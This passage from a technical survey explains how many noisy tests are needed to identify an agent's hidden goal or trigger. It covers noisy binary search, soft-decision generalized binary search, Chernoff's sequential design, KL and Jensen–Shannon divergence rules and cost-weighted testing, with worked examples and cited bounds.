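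Balcan and colleagues prove that this advantage extends to any list with a finite VC dimension and any distribution. In each case, some method has a true sample complexity that grows more slowly than 1/ε for every goal. They often save many more tests by dividing a difficult list into easier ones. In the example, one list contains only the goal of never acting, and the other contains all ranges of nonzero width. The tester searches both lists in parallel, splitting her tests between them, and then compares the resulting goals on situations where they disagree.

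The tester can't use these results to decide when to stop, because the number of tests depends on the width of the range, which she doesn't know. After 50 tests without an action, she may already have the right answer, or the agent may act over a range that covers 1% of situations. Balcan and colleagues point out that the distinction between the two test counts disappears if the bound has to hold for all goals at once. In the trigger table, a tester who names goal 0 until she sees a deviation may be right from the start, but the worst case is still seven tests.

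Even the true number of tests needed does not always grow as slowly as a power of log(1/ε). Balcan and colleagues construct an infinite tree in which each situation is a branching point and each goal makes the agent act along a single path from the root. The number of branches grows so quickly that finding the next step is like searching an ever longer trigger table. For arbitrarily small tolerances ε, the tester needs on the order of 1/√ε tests, even though the VC dimension is only 1.

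## Responses with independent errors

In the methods so far, a single wrong response can permanently rule out the true goal. Under *independent noise*, each response is wrong with probability α < 1/2, independently on every run. The same test can then give different responses on different runs, so a plan's length is its total number of runs, including repeats.

When each response in the threshold table is wrong with probability α = 0.1, binary search finds the right goal only if all three responses are correct, which has probability 0.9³, or 73%. With a million thresholds, the tester needs 20 correct responses, and the probability falls to 12%.

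Extra runs reduce the risk of a wrong answer but never remove it, because every sequence of responses has a nonzero probability under every goal. The tester therefore chooses a small number δ and looks for a plan whose probability of leading to a wrong answer is at most δ, whichever goal is true. The examples below use δ = 0.01.

### Repeating each test

The simplest remedy is to run each GBS test R times and act on the majority response. The majority can be wrong only if at least half of the R responses are wrong, which exceeds the expected share by 1/2 − α or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

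e^(−2R(1/2 − α)²).

If GBS needs n₀ tests without noise, the probability that any of the n₀ majorities is wrong is at most n₀ times as large. It is at most δ if R is at least ln(n₀/δ) / (2(1/2 − α)²), so the total number of runs is about

n₀ · ln(n₀/δ) / (2(1/2 − α)²).

Nowak gives the same formula without the 2 in the denominator.

For the threshold table, n₀ = 3 and the formula gives 18 repetitions of each test, or 54 runs. Exact binomial probabilities show that seven repetitions are enough, or 21 runs. The majority is then wrong with probability 0.27% for each test, and the probability of an error in any of the three tests is 0.8%. With five repetitions, it would be 2.5%. The trigger table needs seven tests in the worst case, with nine repetitions each, or 63 runs.

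She can save runs by stopping once four of the seven responses agree, since the rest can't change the majority. This lowers the average number of runs for the threshold table from 21 to 13.3.

In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, Gu and Xu (2023) describe another stopping rule. The tester starts with even odds between the two possible responses, updates the odds after each run and stops when one response is likely enough to be correct. At α = 0.1, each run multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the response she observes, so a lead of three gives odds of 729 to 1, which is enough here. Her total probability of error is 0.4%. She needs 11.2 runs on average, but an unlucky sequence can last much longer than 21 runs.

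The number of repetitions depends on n₀, because a longer plan has more chances to go wrong. Nowak points out that a tester with no better limit on n₀ must assume it could be as large as N. The tester can avoid this assumption by allowing the i-th test an error probability of δ/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most δ however long the search lasts, and the total number of runs is still of order n₀ · log(n₀/δ) for a fixed α.

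If GBS needs about log N tests without noise, repeating each test to correct for errors takes about log N · log(log N/δ) runs in total. Nowak conjectures that no method based on repeating tests can remove the extra logarithmic factor.

### Weighting the goals

Nowak's alternative, *soft-decision GBS*, keeps every goal and gives each a starting weight of 1/N. After each run, the tester multiplies the weight of every goal that predicted the observed response by 1 − β and the weight of every other goal by β, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. After the last test, she names the goal with the largest weight.

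Bayes' rule would set β = α. Nowak uses a damped version, with β between α and 1/2. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.25, a response changes the odds between two goals by a factor of 3, instead of 9 under Bayes' rule.

Suppose the true goal is 5 and the agent wrongly refuses the detour of 4 steps. The probabilities of goals 0 to 3 rise from 12.5% to 18.75% each, and those of goals 4 to 7 fall to 6.25%. The detour of 3 steps now splits the total probability most evenly. If the agent accepts it, goal 3 rises to 30% and every other goal has 10%. Goal 5 has regained most of the probability it lost, and further correct responses can still make it the most probable goal.

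The guarantee concerns the odds against the true goal, which are the total weight of the wrong goals divided by the weight of the true one. A run changes these odds only through the wrong goals that disagree with the true goal on that test. A correct response multiplies their weight relative to the true goal by β/(1 − β), and an error multiplies it by (1 − β)/β. The average factor is

(1 − α) · β/(1 − β) + α · (1 − β)/β.

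With β = 0.25, the best choice at α = 0.1, this is 0.9/3 + 0.1 · 3 = 0.6, so the disagreeing goals lose 40% of their relative weight on average. With β = 0.1 it is 0.9/9 + 0.1 · 9 = 1, so their average weight doesn't fall, because each of the rare errors multiplies the odds by 9. Bayes' rule without damping can still find the goal, but this proof does not establish that.

The proof also requires enough of the wrong goals' weight to disagree with the true goal. Choosing the most even test doesn't ensure this on every run. Suppose goal 4 has 80% of the weight, goals 0 to 3 share 10%, and goals 5 to 7 share the other 10%. Goals with 90% of the weight accept the 4-step detour, goals with 10% accept the 5-step detour, and no test is more even than these two. Only the 4-step detour separates goal 4 from goal 2, and only the 5-step detour separates it from goal 6, so with either test, goal 4 may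 agree with the true goal.

The tester doesn't know which case she is in, so she chooses between the two detours at random, with equal probability. On average, wrong goals with at least a quarter of the wrong goals' total weight then disagree with the true goal. This also holds if the true goal is 4, because each wrong goal disagrees with it on exactly one of the two detours. In Nowak's modified algorithm, the tester makes this random choice whenever the weighted prediction jumps from a strong "yes" to a strong "no" between two neighbouring tests. Otherwise, she runs the test whose weighted prediction is closest to an even split.

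The argument requires a 1-neighbourly table. If two goals could change their responses together between neighbouring tests, one might be the true goal while the other had nearly all the weight, and neither test would separate them.

Under this condition, each run multiplies the average odds against the true goal by at most 1 − λ, where

λ = min{(1 − c*)/2, 1/4} · (1 − β(1 − α)/(1 − β) − α(1 − β)/β)

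and c* is the coherence parameter. The odds start at N − 1. The tester can name a wrong goal only if the odds against the true goal are at least 1, and the probability of this is no larger than their average. After n runs, the probability of error is therefore at most

N(1 − λ)ⁿ ≤ N · e^(−λn).

This is at most δ once n reaches ln(N/δ)/λ.

In the threshold table, counting the detours of 0 and 8 steps, c* = 0 and k = 1. With β = 0.25, λ = 0.4/4 = 0.1, so the guarantee for soft-decision GBS requires ln(800)/0.1, or about 67 runs. Repetition needs only 21, by an exact calculation for this table. The 67 comes from a general inequality, so soft-decision GBS may well need fewer runs.

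Soft-decision GBS has the better guarantee on long lists. Each doubling of N adds ln 2/0.1, or 6.9 runs, to its guarantee. With repetition, each doubling adds a test of at least seven runs and slowly raises the number of repetitions per test. If every test has the same number of repetitions, soft-decision GBS first has the better guarantee at 4,096 thresholds, where its guarantee is 130 runs and repetition needs 132.

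The value λ = 0.1 also holds for the goals based on weighted sums of features, provided the features can take any value. The theorem gives no guarantee for the trigger table, because c* = 1 and k = 2.

The tester needs only an upper limit on α. If β = 0.25 and the true error rate is 5% instead of 10%, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.13. Without an upper limit, she can use the responses she sees to decide how many times to repeat each test. The total number of tests is then still of order log N · log(log N/δ) when GBS needs about log N tests. Nowak leaves open whether the extra logarithm can be avoided in that case.

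### The information limit

With N equally likely goals, the tester has to learn log₂ N bits. A noisy yes-or-no response provides at most

I(α) = 1 + α log₂ α + (1 − α) log₂(1 − α)

bits. This is the *capacity* of a channel that flips each bit with probability α. The agent's responses act as such a channel, with the number of the true goal as the message. Any plan with a small probability of error therefore needs, on average, about

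log₂ N / I(α)

runs or more. At α = 0.1 the capacity is 0.531 bits, so the limit for eight goals is about 5.6 runs. At α = 0.4 the capacity is only 0.029 bits and the limit is 103 runs. As α approaches 1/2, the limit grows as 1/(1/2 − α)², as does the cost of repetition.

Strictly, the limit on the average number of runs should be multiplied by about 1 − δ, because a tester who may be wrong with probability δ can, with nearly that probability, skip all the runs and name a goal at random. Gretta and Price (2023) use this trick in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, in an algorithm whose name starts with "Silly". At δ = 0.01 the trick saves at most 1% of the runs.

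The limit depends only on N and α, so it is also 5.6 runs for the trigger table, which takes seven tests even without noise. It is also calculated as if every run provided the full capacity, which requires an exactly even split of the weight each time. As one goal gains most of the weight, the remaining tests split it less evenly and provide less information.

The tester also has to make sure that her answer is right, and this adds a cost that depends on δ. For thresholds with a fixed error rate, Gu and Xu prove that the best average number of runs is

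(1 − δ) · log₂ N / I(α) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2α) · log₂((1 − α)/α)),

apart from a factor that approaches 1 as N grows. The second term is twice the cost of settling the response to one test with error probability δ. This matches the threshold table's teaching dimension of 2.

For eight goals, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the two terms are 5.6 and 5.2, which add up to 10.8 runs. The formula is accurate only for long lists, but the rule that stops at a lead of three takes 11.2 runs, which is close to this total. If δ is one in a million, the second term rises to 15.7, nearly three times the first.

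Nowak's bound divides both ln N and ln(1/δ) by the same λ. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri, 2013) shows that soft-decision GBS is suboptimal in general and proposes a rule whose bound has a separate rate for each term. The rule chooses tests by a measure based on KL divergence, which is the expected log-likelihood ratio per response between two goals.

### Noisy binary search

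Researchers have studied thresholds far more closely than other tables. Burnashev and Zigangirov published a weighting algorithm in Russian in 1974. With a uniform prior, it needs at most

(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − α)/α)) / I(α)

runs on average, or about 24 for the threshold table. Computer scientists who worked on algorithms overlooked it for decades.

Ben Or and Hassidim, in *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning*, proposed essentially the same method again. A later version of their work has the title *The Bayesian Learner is Optimal for Noisy Binary Search*. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2025), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, found two serious gaps in the proofs:

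- The analysis sorts the runs by position and treats the responses within any stretch as independent. But the position of each run depends on earlier responses. In the coin example, the longest detour the tester tries must have ended in a refusal, because an acceptance would have led her to try a longer one.
- It divides the total information needed by the average information per run to get the average number of runs. This step needs a further theorem about when the search stops, and that theorem may add runs.

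Dereniowski and colleagues prove a bound of

(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / I(α)

for an algorithm of the same kind. When no test halves the weight exactly, the tester chooses at random between the two nearest tests, with probabilities that imitate an exact halving. At α = 0.1 the new bound is almost the same as the old one. But the last term in the 1974 bound grows without limit as errors become rarer. At an error rate of one in a million, it adds about 20 runs, although binary search without errors needs only three for eight goals.

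The following table gives the number of runs for thresholds at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01:

| Method | 8 goals | 1,024 goals | 1,048,576 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of a fixed number of repetitions | 21 | 90 | 220 |
| Repetition until one response has a sufficient lead, average | 11.2 | 50 | 100 |
| Soft-decision GBS, guarantee | 67 | 116 | 185 |
| Best weighting algorithm, guaranteed average | 24 | 37 | 56 |
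| log₂ N divided by capacity | 5.6 | 18.8 | 37.7 |

For a million goals, the best guarantee is at most 1.5 times the information limit, while repeating each test a fixed number of times takes almost six times the limit.

All these figures assume the same error rate for every detour. A real agent would probably be less reliable near its threshold. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, study a model that allows for this. The tester has a row of n coins with unknown probabilities of heads, and knows only that the probability never falls from one coin to the next. She looks for where it crosses a target such as 1/2, and may name any place where it comes within ε of the target. In the detour example, an agent might accept a detour of 1 step almost always, 4 steps 55% of the time and 7 steps almost never. The tester no longer needs to know the response table,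 only the order of the tests.

Repeating each comparison takes on the order of log n · log log n / ε² flips in this model, because each of the log n comparisons must have an error probability of about 1/log n. Karp and Kleinberg give two algorithms that each avoid the log log n factor. One keeps a weight for each coin. The other runs ordinary binary search but goes back to an earlier comparison if new flips suggest that it chose the wrong half. Both find an acceptable place with probability at least 3/4, and no algorithm can reduce the number of flips by more than a constant factor.

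The hidden constants are too large for either algorithm to be practical. Gretta and Price estimate that the better one beats simple repetition only if n exceeds 2 to the power e³¹, a number with more than eight trillion digits. They propose another method that uses most of its runs for a Bayesian search without extra damping. If many coins are close to the target, no single place gains most of the weight, but the search keeps returning to acceptable places. The tester therefore sorts the list of places the search visited, picks a few evenly spaced entries, and uses a cruder search to choose among them.

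In simulations with ε = 0.1 and at least a thousand coins, this method needed fewer flips than repetition, and repetition needed fewer than either of Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms. With a billion coins, repetition used 2.3 times as many flips as this method.

Most of the exact results concern the average number of runs. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) describes finding matching upper and lower bounds as an important open problem when the number of runs is fixed in advance. Gretta and Price later settled the part of the bound that depends on the number of candidates, n, when ε is not too small. They prove that a tester who is right with probability 1 − δ must, with nearly that probability, use almost (log₂ n)/C runs, where C is the capacity.

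### Converting any noise-free plan

Most tables have no order like that of the thresholds, and many don't meet Nowak's conditions. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, shows that any active learning algorithm designed for error-free responses can be made to tolerate independent errors. The error rate may differ from test to test and from goal to goal, as long as it stays below 1/2 by a fixed margin. As Li and colleagues describe it, the conversion repeats each test enough times to turn a plan with an average cost of C tests into one with an average cost of order

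C · log C · log log C.

The structure of the table affects this bound only through C. The conversion adds repeats to the noiseless plan, so a table that needs many tests without noise still needs many, while one that needs few still needs fairly few. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) cites Kääriäinen for the conclusion that this kind of noise changes the number of queries only by constant and logarithmic factors.

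Li and colleagues apply the conversion to the greedy rule with a uniform prior. Let Q* again be the lowest average cost without noise. Their bound on the greedy rule, of order Q* · log N / log Q*, becomes

Q* · log N · log log N

after conversion, because the log Q* in the denominator cancels most of the extra logarithm. The earlier analysis of the greedy rule gave Q* · log² N · log log N.

Kääriäinen doubts that this noise model is more realistic than assuming no noise. An agent that misjudges a 4-step detour once may misjudge it the same way every time, and a majority of seven runs would then be wrong as often as a single run.

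## Chernoff's sequential testing and divergence-based rates

Few agents err equally often on every test. An agent that values a coin at about 4 steps might accept a 1-step detour 99% of the time, a 4-step detour 60% of the time and a 7-step detour almost never. To describe such an agent, we let each cell of the response table hold any probability, but still assume that repeated runs of a test are independent. Two goals may then differ a lot on one test and only slightly on another, so the tester needs a measure of how well each test separates each pair of goals.

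### KL divergence

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds that it is biased by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The logarithms of these factors add up over successive flips. If the coin really is biased, a flip adds on average

0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37

to the total. This average is the *KL divergence* of the biased coin from the fair one. In general, if a test produces response y with probability p(y) under goal g and q(y) under goal h, the divergence is

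D(g‖h) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The divergence is zero only if both goals give every response the same probability.

The order of the two goals matters. If the coin is fair, each flip adds 0.51 nats on average in favour of "fair". Tails are strong evidence against the biased coin, and a fair coin produces them five times as often as the biased one. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln 100 = 4.6 nats, or about 9 flips if the coin is fair and 12.5 if it is biased.

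In the threshold and trigger tables with an error rate of 0.1, each run of a test provides 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76 nats if two goals predict different responses, and zero if they predict the same response.

### Chernoff's procedure

The standard way to choose tests by their divergences dates from 1959. Chernoff (1992), in *Sequential Design of Experiments*, a reprint of the original paper, starts from a scientist whose first experiments are tentative and who becomes more definite about the underlying theory as data come in. The procedure works in a similar way:

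1. After each response, update the probability of every goal by Bayes' rule.
2. Take the likeliest goal, g, as a provisional guess.
3. Draw the next test at random from the mix of tests that best separates g from its closest rival.
4. Stop when some goal's probability exceeds 1 − δ, and name that goal.

The mix in step 3 is the one that achieves

D*(g) = max over λ of min over h ≠ g of Σ λ(x) · Dₓ(g‖h),

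where λ(x) is the share of runs given to test x, and Dₓ is the divergence on that test. The formula contains a minimum because the tester can't stop until she has ruled out every rival, so the rival that loses ground most slowly determines how long she needs.

Mixing can do better than any fixed set of tests. Suppose g has three rivals and there are three tests, each of which separates g from a different pair of them. No single test rules out all three rivals, but any two together do. If the tester runs all three tests equally often, two thirds of the runs separate g from any given rival. If the tester runs only two tests equally often, then for two of the rivals, only half of the runs do.

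Chernoff's proof assumed that every test separates every pair of goals at least slightly. The worked tables don't meet this condition, since a 4-step detour can't distinguish threshold goal 5 from goal 6. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) describes a remedy that Chernoff suggested. The tester occasionally uses a mix of tests that separates all pairs, for example on runs 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. These runs make up 10 of the first 100 but only 100 of the first 10,000. Naghshvar and Javidi's own version uses such a mix until one goal's probability passes a threshold above one half, then switches to Chernoff's mix.

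### The leading cost

For small δ, the average number of runs when g is the true goal is approximately

ln(1/δ) / D*(g).

The procedure achieves this because evidence builds up against any wrong guess, so the tester spends most of a long search testing the true goal g. Each of those runs adds, on average, at least D*(g) nats of evidence for g against every rival, and she needs about ln(1/δ) nats against each.

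No plan can do much better. Take any plan that names the true goal with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever goal is true. If g is true, let n(x) be the average number of times the plan runs test x. The average total evidence for g over a rival h is then exactly

Σ n(x) · Dₓ(g‖h).

This identity holds even though the tester chooses each test based on earlier responses and decides when to stop. In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, Balsubramani (2026) uses it as the first step in proving a family of lower bounds.

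The next step is to find how large this total must be. The plan names g with probability at least 1 − δ if g is true, and at most δ if h is true. Reducing the full record of responses to the single fact of whether the tester named g cannot increase the divergence between the two cases. The total must therefore be at least

(1 − 2δ) · ln((1 − δ)/δ),

which is 4.50 nats at δ = 0.01, compared with ln(1/δ) = 4.61. The same requirement applies to every rival. If the plan averages n runs, the shares n(x)/n form a mix of tests, and under any mix some rival faces at most D*(g) nats per run. So n · D*(g) must be at least 4.50, which almost matches what the procedure achieves.

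Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended Chernoff's results from finite to infinite lists.

### What each goal costs to confirm

The leading term for the worked tables at an error rate of 0.1 and δ = 0.01 is as follows:

| True goal | Best mix of tests | D* in nats | Leading term in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold goal 0 or 7 | one detour | 1.76 | 2.6 |
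| Threshold goals 1 to 6 | two detours, half the runs each | 0.88 | 5.2 |
| Trigger goals 1 to 7 | the goal's own situation | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| No trigger (goal 0) | all seven situations equally | 0.25 | 18.3 |

In every row, the best mix divides the runs equally among the tests in the goal's smallest teaching set. If the threshold goal is 3, half of the runs therefore use a test that separates it from any given neighbouring goal. If the agent has no trigger, only a seventh of the runs use a test that separates its goal from any given one of the seven rivals.

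The values in the last column are 2.6 times the teaching set sizes, which are 1, 2, 1 and 7 tests. When all tests have the same error rate, the leading term is the number of runs needed to cover every rival, as with teaching sets, except that the tester may use fractions of tests. In the example with three rivals and three tests, the smallest teaching set has two tests, but an equal mix of all three needs only the equivalent of 1.5 tests, or 3.9 runs.

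The number of runs needed therefore depends heavily on which goal is true, and "no trigger" takes the most runs to confirm. Reducing δ by a factor of ten adds 1.3 runs if the agent has a trigger and 9.2 if it has none. With 999 possible triggers, the leading term rises to about 2,600 runs for an agent without a trigger but stays at 2.6 for an agent with one.

### When the leading term misleads

The figure of 2.6 runs is too low as a total for an unknown trigger. Even without noise, a tester who tries the seven situations in order needs four tests on average to find the trigger, and with 999 situations she needs 500. The formula leaves out the tests needed to find the most likely goal, because their number doesn't grow as δ shrinks. For a fixed list and an extremely small δ, these tests are a negligible share of the total, but at δ = 0.01 they can be most of it.

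In the threshold table, the leading term averages 4.6 runs over the eight goals, which is below the limit of 5.6 runs set by channel capacity.

Rounding also increases the number of runs needed. To give "no trigger" a probability of 99%, starting from a uniform prior, the tester needs responses without a deviation to outnumber deviations by at least three in each situation, a combined lead of 21 over seven situations. Each run adds 0.8 to the lead on average, so she needs about 26 runs instead of 18.3. At δ = 10⁻⁶ she needs 65 runs instead of 55, a smaller relative difference.

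The theory guarantees only that the ratio between the procedure's cost and the best possible cost approaches 1. Naghshvar and Javidi's bounds for their version of the procedure still allow the difference between the two costs to grow as fast as the ¾ power of log(1/δ). Meeter, Pirie and Blot note in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* that Chernoff obtained his results by letting the cost of sampling approach zero, which in effect allows large samples. In their examples, minor changes to his procedure gave better results.

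Chernoff's procedure can be slow when the list of candidates is long. Suppose the agent has exactly one of 1,024 triggers, and the tester may put any combination of them into one situation. Whichever trigger the tester currently guesses, the situation that best separates it from the others contains that trigger alone. Chernoff's procedure therefore tries triggers one at a time, and on average goes through about half of them before it first reaches the right one. A noisy binary search would instead include triggers that together hold half of the remaining probability in each situation, and would find the right one in about 19 runs.

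### Separate rates for search and verification

Naghshvar and Javidi treat the number of goals and the error probability together. With a uniform prior, their lower bound on the average number of runs has the form

log N / I + log(1/δ) / D,

minus smaller terms. Here I is the most information that a single run of any test can provide about which goal is true, and D is the largest divergence between any two goals on any test. The first term is the cost of searching the list. The second is the cost of verifying the answer once one goal is well ahead. Their upper bound has the same two parts, but its rates depend on how well the available tests separate each goal from a weighted average of its rivals.

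The policy behind the upper bound also has two phases. In the example with 1,024 triggers, the tester first puts random selections of triggers into each situation. When one trigger's probability passes the threshold, she switches to testing that trigger alone. If the error rate is 0.1 regardless of how many triggers a situation contains, the leading terms are 18.8 runs for the search and 2.6 for verification. A tester who used binary search throughout would need 12.5 runs for verification, because a situation that contains many triggers is a poor way to check one of them.

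Naghshvar and Javidi prove that in this example the two-phase policy is optimal in the limit for both large N and small δ. For other tables, the upper and lower bounds may be far apart. The lower bound uses only the most favourable test and pair of goals, so it doesn't account for the tests needed to rule out triggers one by one.

Their lower bound also implies that testing is sometimes not worthwhile. Let L be the penalty for a wrong answer, measured in tests. If L is below log N / I and the list of goals is long enough, the best plan is to run no tests and name a goal at random, because even a short search would take more tests than the reduced chance of error is worth. For 1,024 goals and an error rate of 0.1, log N / I is about 19 tests.

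### The extrinsic Jensen–Shannon rule

A fixed switch between phases is not essential. Naghshvar and colleagues propose a single rule that moves from search to verification by itself. For each test, the tester calculates

EJS(x) = Σ p(g) · D(g's prediction ‖ the average prediction of g's rivals),

where p(g) is the current probability of goal g, and the average weights each rival by its own current probability. She then runs the test with the largest value. The quantity is called the *extrinsic Jensen–Shannon divergence*.

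With eight equally likely goals and an error rate of 0.1, the 4-step detour in the threshold table has an EJS value of 0.47 nats, and any situation in the trigger table has a value of 0.26. The rule therefore favours even splits early in the search, and later favours tests that check the leading goal. Suppose trigger 5 has reached 99% probability and the other goals share the rest. Another run of situation 5 provides only 0.02 nats of mutual information, because the tester is already almost sure of the answer. Its EJS value is 1.76 nats, the full divergence between trigger 5 and its rivals.

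The proof uses the average log-odds of the goals, Σ p(g) · ln(p(g)/(1 − p(g))). Each run of test x raises this average by exactly EJS(x) in expectation. It starts at −ln(N − 1) and is about ln(1/δ) when the search ends. If there is always a test with an EJS value of at least a, the tester needs roughly (ln N + ln(1/δ))/a runs. If a higher value b is available once one goal has most of the probability, the bound becomes ln N / a + ln(1/δ) / b, plus smaller terms.

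Naghshvar and colleagues calculate these rates for three kinds of table. With 1,024 goals, an error rate of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the leading terms are:

| Table | Search | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers without goal 0 | 4,038 | 2.6 |
| Thresholds | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| A test for every way of dividing the list | 18.8 | 2.6 |

The last kind is the only one for which the rule is provably optimal in the limit for both N and δ. For thresholds, verification takes 12.5 runs in the proof but 5.2 with Chernoff's mix. The first row leaves out the agent with no trigger, which is the hardest to confirm. With 1,023 triggers on the list, the leading term for that agent is about 2,680 runs.

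The lower-order terms can be large. For thresholds, the simpler of the paper's two explicit upper bounds is 99 runs, while the paper's explicit lower bound is 5. The two-part upper bound is much worse at this size because it includes a constant that exceeds 3,000 runs for a table with a test for every division.

The paper also compares the rule with soft-decision GBS in simulations, using tables with a test for every division and an error rate of 20%. The rule did better both when the number of runs was fixed and when the tester stopped at a chosen level of confidence, though these tables suit it well. Naghshvar and colleagues also caution that a gap between the theoretical bounds for two methods may come from a loose analysis of the older one.

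The rule looks only one test ahead. Chernoff (1973) notes in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* that such short-sighted rules seem to give satisfactory results in many cases, but that researchers seldom compare them with optimal ones.

### Tests with unequal costs

Some tests take longer or cost more than others. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs*, adapt Chernoff's procedure to minimise the total cost instead of the number of runs. This total is the average number of runs times the average cost per run. For each provisional guess g, the tester should therefore choose the mix with the largest value of

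(smallest average divergence from any rival) / (average cost per run).

A computer can find this mix by solving a linear programme.

A tempting shortcut is to divide each test's divergence by its cost and then apply Chernoff's formula unchanged. This can be very wasteful. Suppose the tester wants to confirm threshold goal 3, the 3-step detour costs 1 unit, and the 4-step detour costs 4. There is also a special test that costs 10, on which goal 3 predicts a different response from all its rivals. At an error rate of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the leading costs are:

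- Chernoff's original mix uses only the special test and costs 26 units.
- The adapted mix splits the runs equally between the two detours and costs 13.
- The shortcut gives 80% of the runs to the 4-step detour and costs 45.

The shortcut goes wrong because dividing by the number of steps makes the 4-step detour seem to provide little evidence against goal 4. The mix therefore includes it more often to compensate, even though it is the longer of the two detours.

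In simulations with 32 hypotheses and 16 tests, each test produced a normally distributed number with a mean near 2 or 8, depending on the hypothesis. The adapted procedure reduced the average cost by up to 50% compared with Chernoff's original and by up to 90% compared with the shortcut.

Vershinin and colleagues' cost model has at least one precedent, although they were surprised to find none in the literature on sequential testing. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Sequential Design with Costs of Experiments*, Kawamura considered two experiments with different costs and asked how to gain the most information per unit cost about which has the higher probability of success.

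### Measuring the gap between a bound and a real procedure

A procedure may use more tests than a lower bound requires because the procedure is wasteful or because the bound is loose. Balsubramani separates these explanations by splitting the standard proof into steps and calculating what each one loses. The first step, the identity for the total evidence, loses nothing. Later steps lose something when they reduce the full record to a summary, replace the procedure's actual error rates with the guaranteed limit δ, choose the best possible mix of tests, or let δ approach zero. All but the last of these losses can be estimated from runs of the procedure, provided its guarantee is a definite number such as δ.

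An example with two goals shows how large the second kind of loss can be. Suppose the error rate is 0.1 and the tester's error probability must be at most δ = 0.01. She repeats one separating test until one response leads by three, because a lead of two would not quite meet the 1% limit. This takes 3.74 runs on average, while the lower bound is 2.56. But a lead of three reduces her error probability to 1 in 730, and the lower bound for that probability exactly equals her average of 3.74 runs. The whole gap therefore comes from the procedure being more accurate than required.

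Balsubramani finds that this is usually the largest loss, both in two-hypothesis sequential tests of this kind and in procedures that identify the best of several trained models. The estimate for the trained models is less certain because it probably overstates the loss. When Chernoff's procedure was applied to items from a national science assessment, a bound based on the actual error rates was much closer to the measured number of tests than the usual limit was.

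The same paper examines plans that fix the number of runs in advance. With two goals and one separating test, a tester needs five runs to keep both error probabilities below 1%. A standard divergence bound, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, shows only that at least two are necessary. A bound based on how much the two response distributions overlap raises this minimum to four. When the two goals give similar response probabilities, the second bound can be nearly twice the first. Its advantage shrinks when the tester chooses tests adaptively.

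## Goals that are nearly indistinguishable

No test can separate two goals with identical rows in the response table, and two goals with almost identical rows may take thousands of tests to separate. The number depends on how the rows differ. If the goals lead to opposite responses in only a few situations, a tester can separate them in one run by testing one of those situations. But if the response probabilities differ by the same small amount in every situation, no choice of test can separate the goals in one run.

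### Sharp disagreement in rare situations

Two goals may disagree in only one kind of situation, which makes up a share p of all the situations the agent meets. A tester who picks from these situations at random needs 1/p tests on average to reach one where the goals disagree. If p is 0.1%, she needs 1,000 tests on average, and 2,995 for a 95% chance of reaching one. The response table shows where the goals disagree, so if she can build that situation herself, one test is enough, or about four runs at an error rate of 0.1.

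A tester who can only choose from situations she has drawn also needs just one test here, after about 1,000 draws. On longer lists, a pool of drawn situations may be a poor substitute for free design. In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, Sharma (2026) studies goals that make the agent act when a weighted sum of features is positive. Only the proportions between the features matter, so a drawn situation with nearly the right proportions can usually replace a designed one. Sharma proves that for these goals a pool requires only slightly more tests than free design if every mix of proportions, or its mirror image, eventually turns up and no possible boundary between acting and not acting contains a positive share of situations.

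If either condition fails, a tester who chooses from a pool of situations may need many more tests than one who designs them. For any tolerance r, there are distributions for which she needs on the order of 1/r tests, however many situations she draws, compared with log(1/r) designed tests. Even when both conditions hold, she can't set in advance a number of draws that will be enough for every distribution.

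Letting the tester design her own tests does not always help either. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares two lists of candidates that look the same when tests must come from a pool. In the first, the agent acts at exactly one of n temperatures, and the tester needs on the order of n tests even if she can set any temperature. In the second, each candidate is a straight line that cuts off one of n points on a curve. A test away from the curve can check many points at once, as the combined triggers did earlier, so the number of tests grows only logarithmically with n.

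### A slight difference on every test

Now suppose that in every test the tester can devise, an agent with goal g says "yes" with probability 1/2 + ε and an agent with goal h with probability 1/2 − ε. A general formula for such mirror-image probabilities, which *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) uses for slot machines, gives the divergence as

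D = 2ε · ln((1/2 + ε)/(1/2 − ε)) ≈ 8ε².

With ε = 0.05, the agent says "yes" either 55% or 45% of the time, depending on its goal, and each run provides D ≈ 0.020 nats of evidence on average. At δ = 0.01, the leading term ln(1/δ)/D is then about 230 runs. With ε = 0.01 it is about 5,800 runs, so a gap one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many runs.

The square appears because chance variation shrinks slowly relative to the expected difference as runs are added. In 100 runs, the tester expects 55 acceptances under g and 45 under h, but the count typically varies by about 5 either way. If she chooses g for counts above 50 and h for counts below, she is wrong about 16% of the time. Quadrupling the runs quadruples the expected difference but only doubles the typical variation.

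A gap of the same size takes fewer runs to detect when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because responses vary less there. If one goal predicts "yes" 11% of the time and the other 1%, the leading term is 27 runs when the first is true and 57 when the second is. A tester who can choose the situations should therefore look for ones in which one of the goals makes the response almost certain.

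### Why no design avoids the cost

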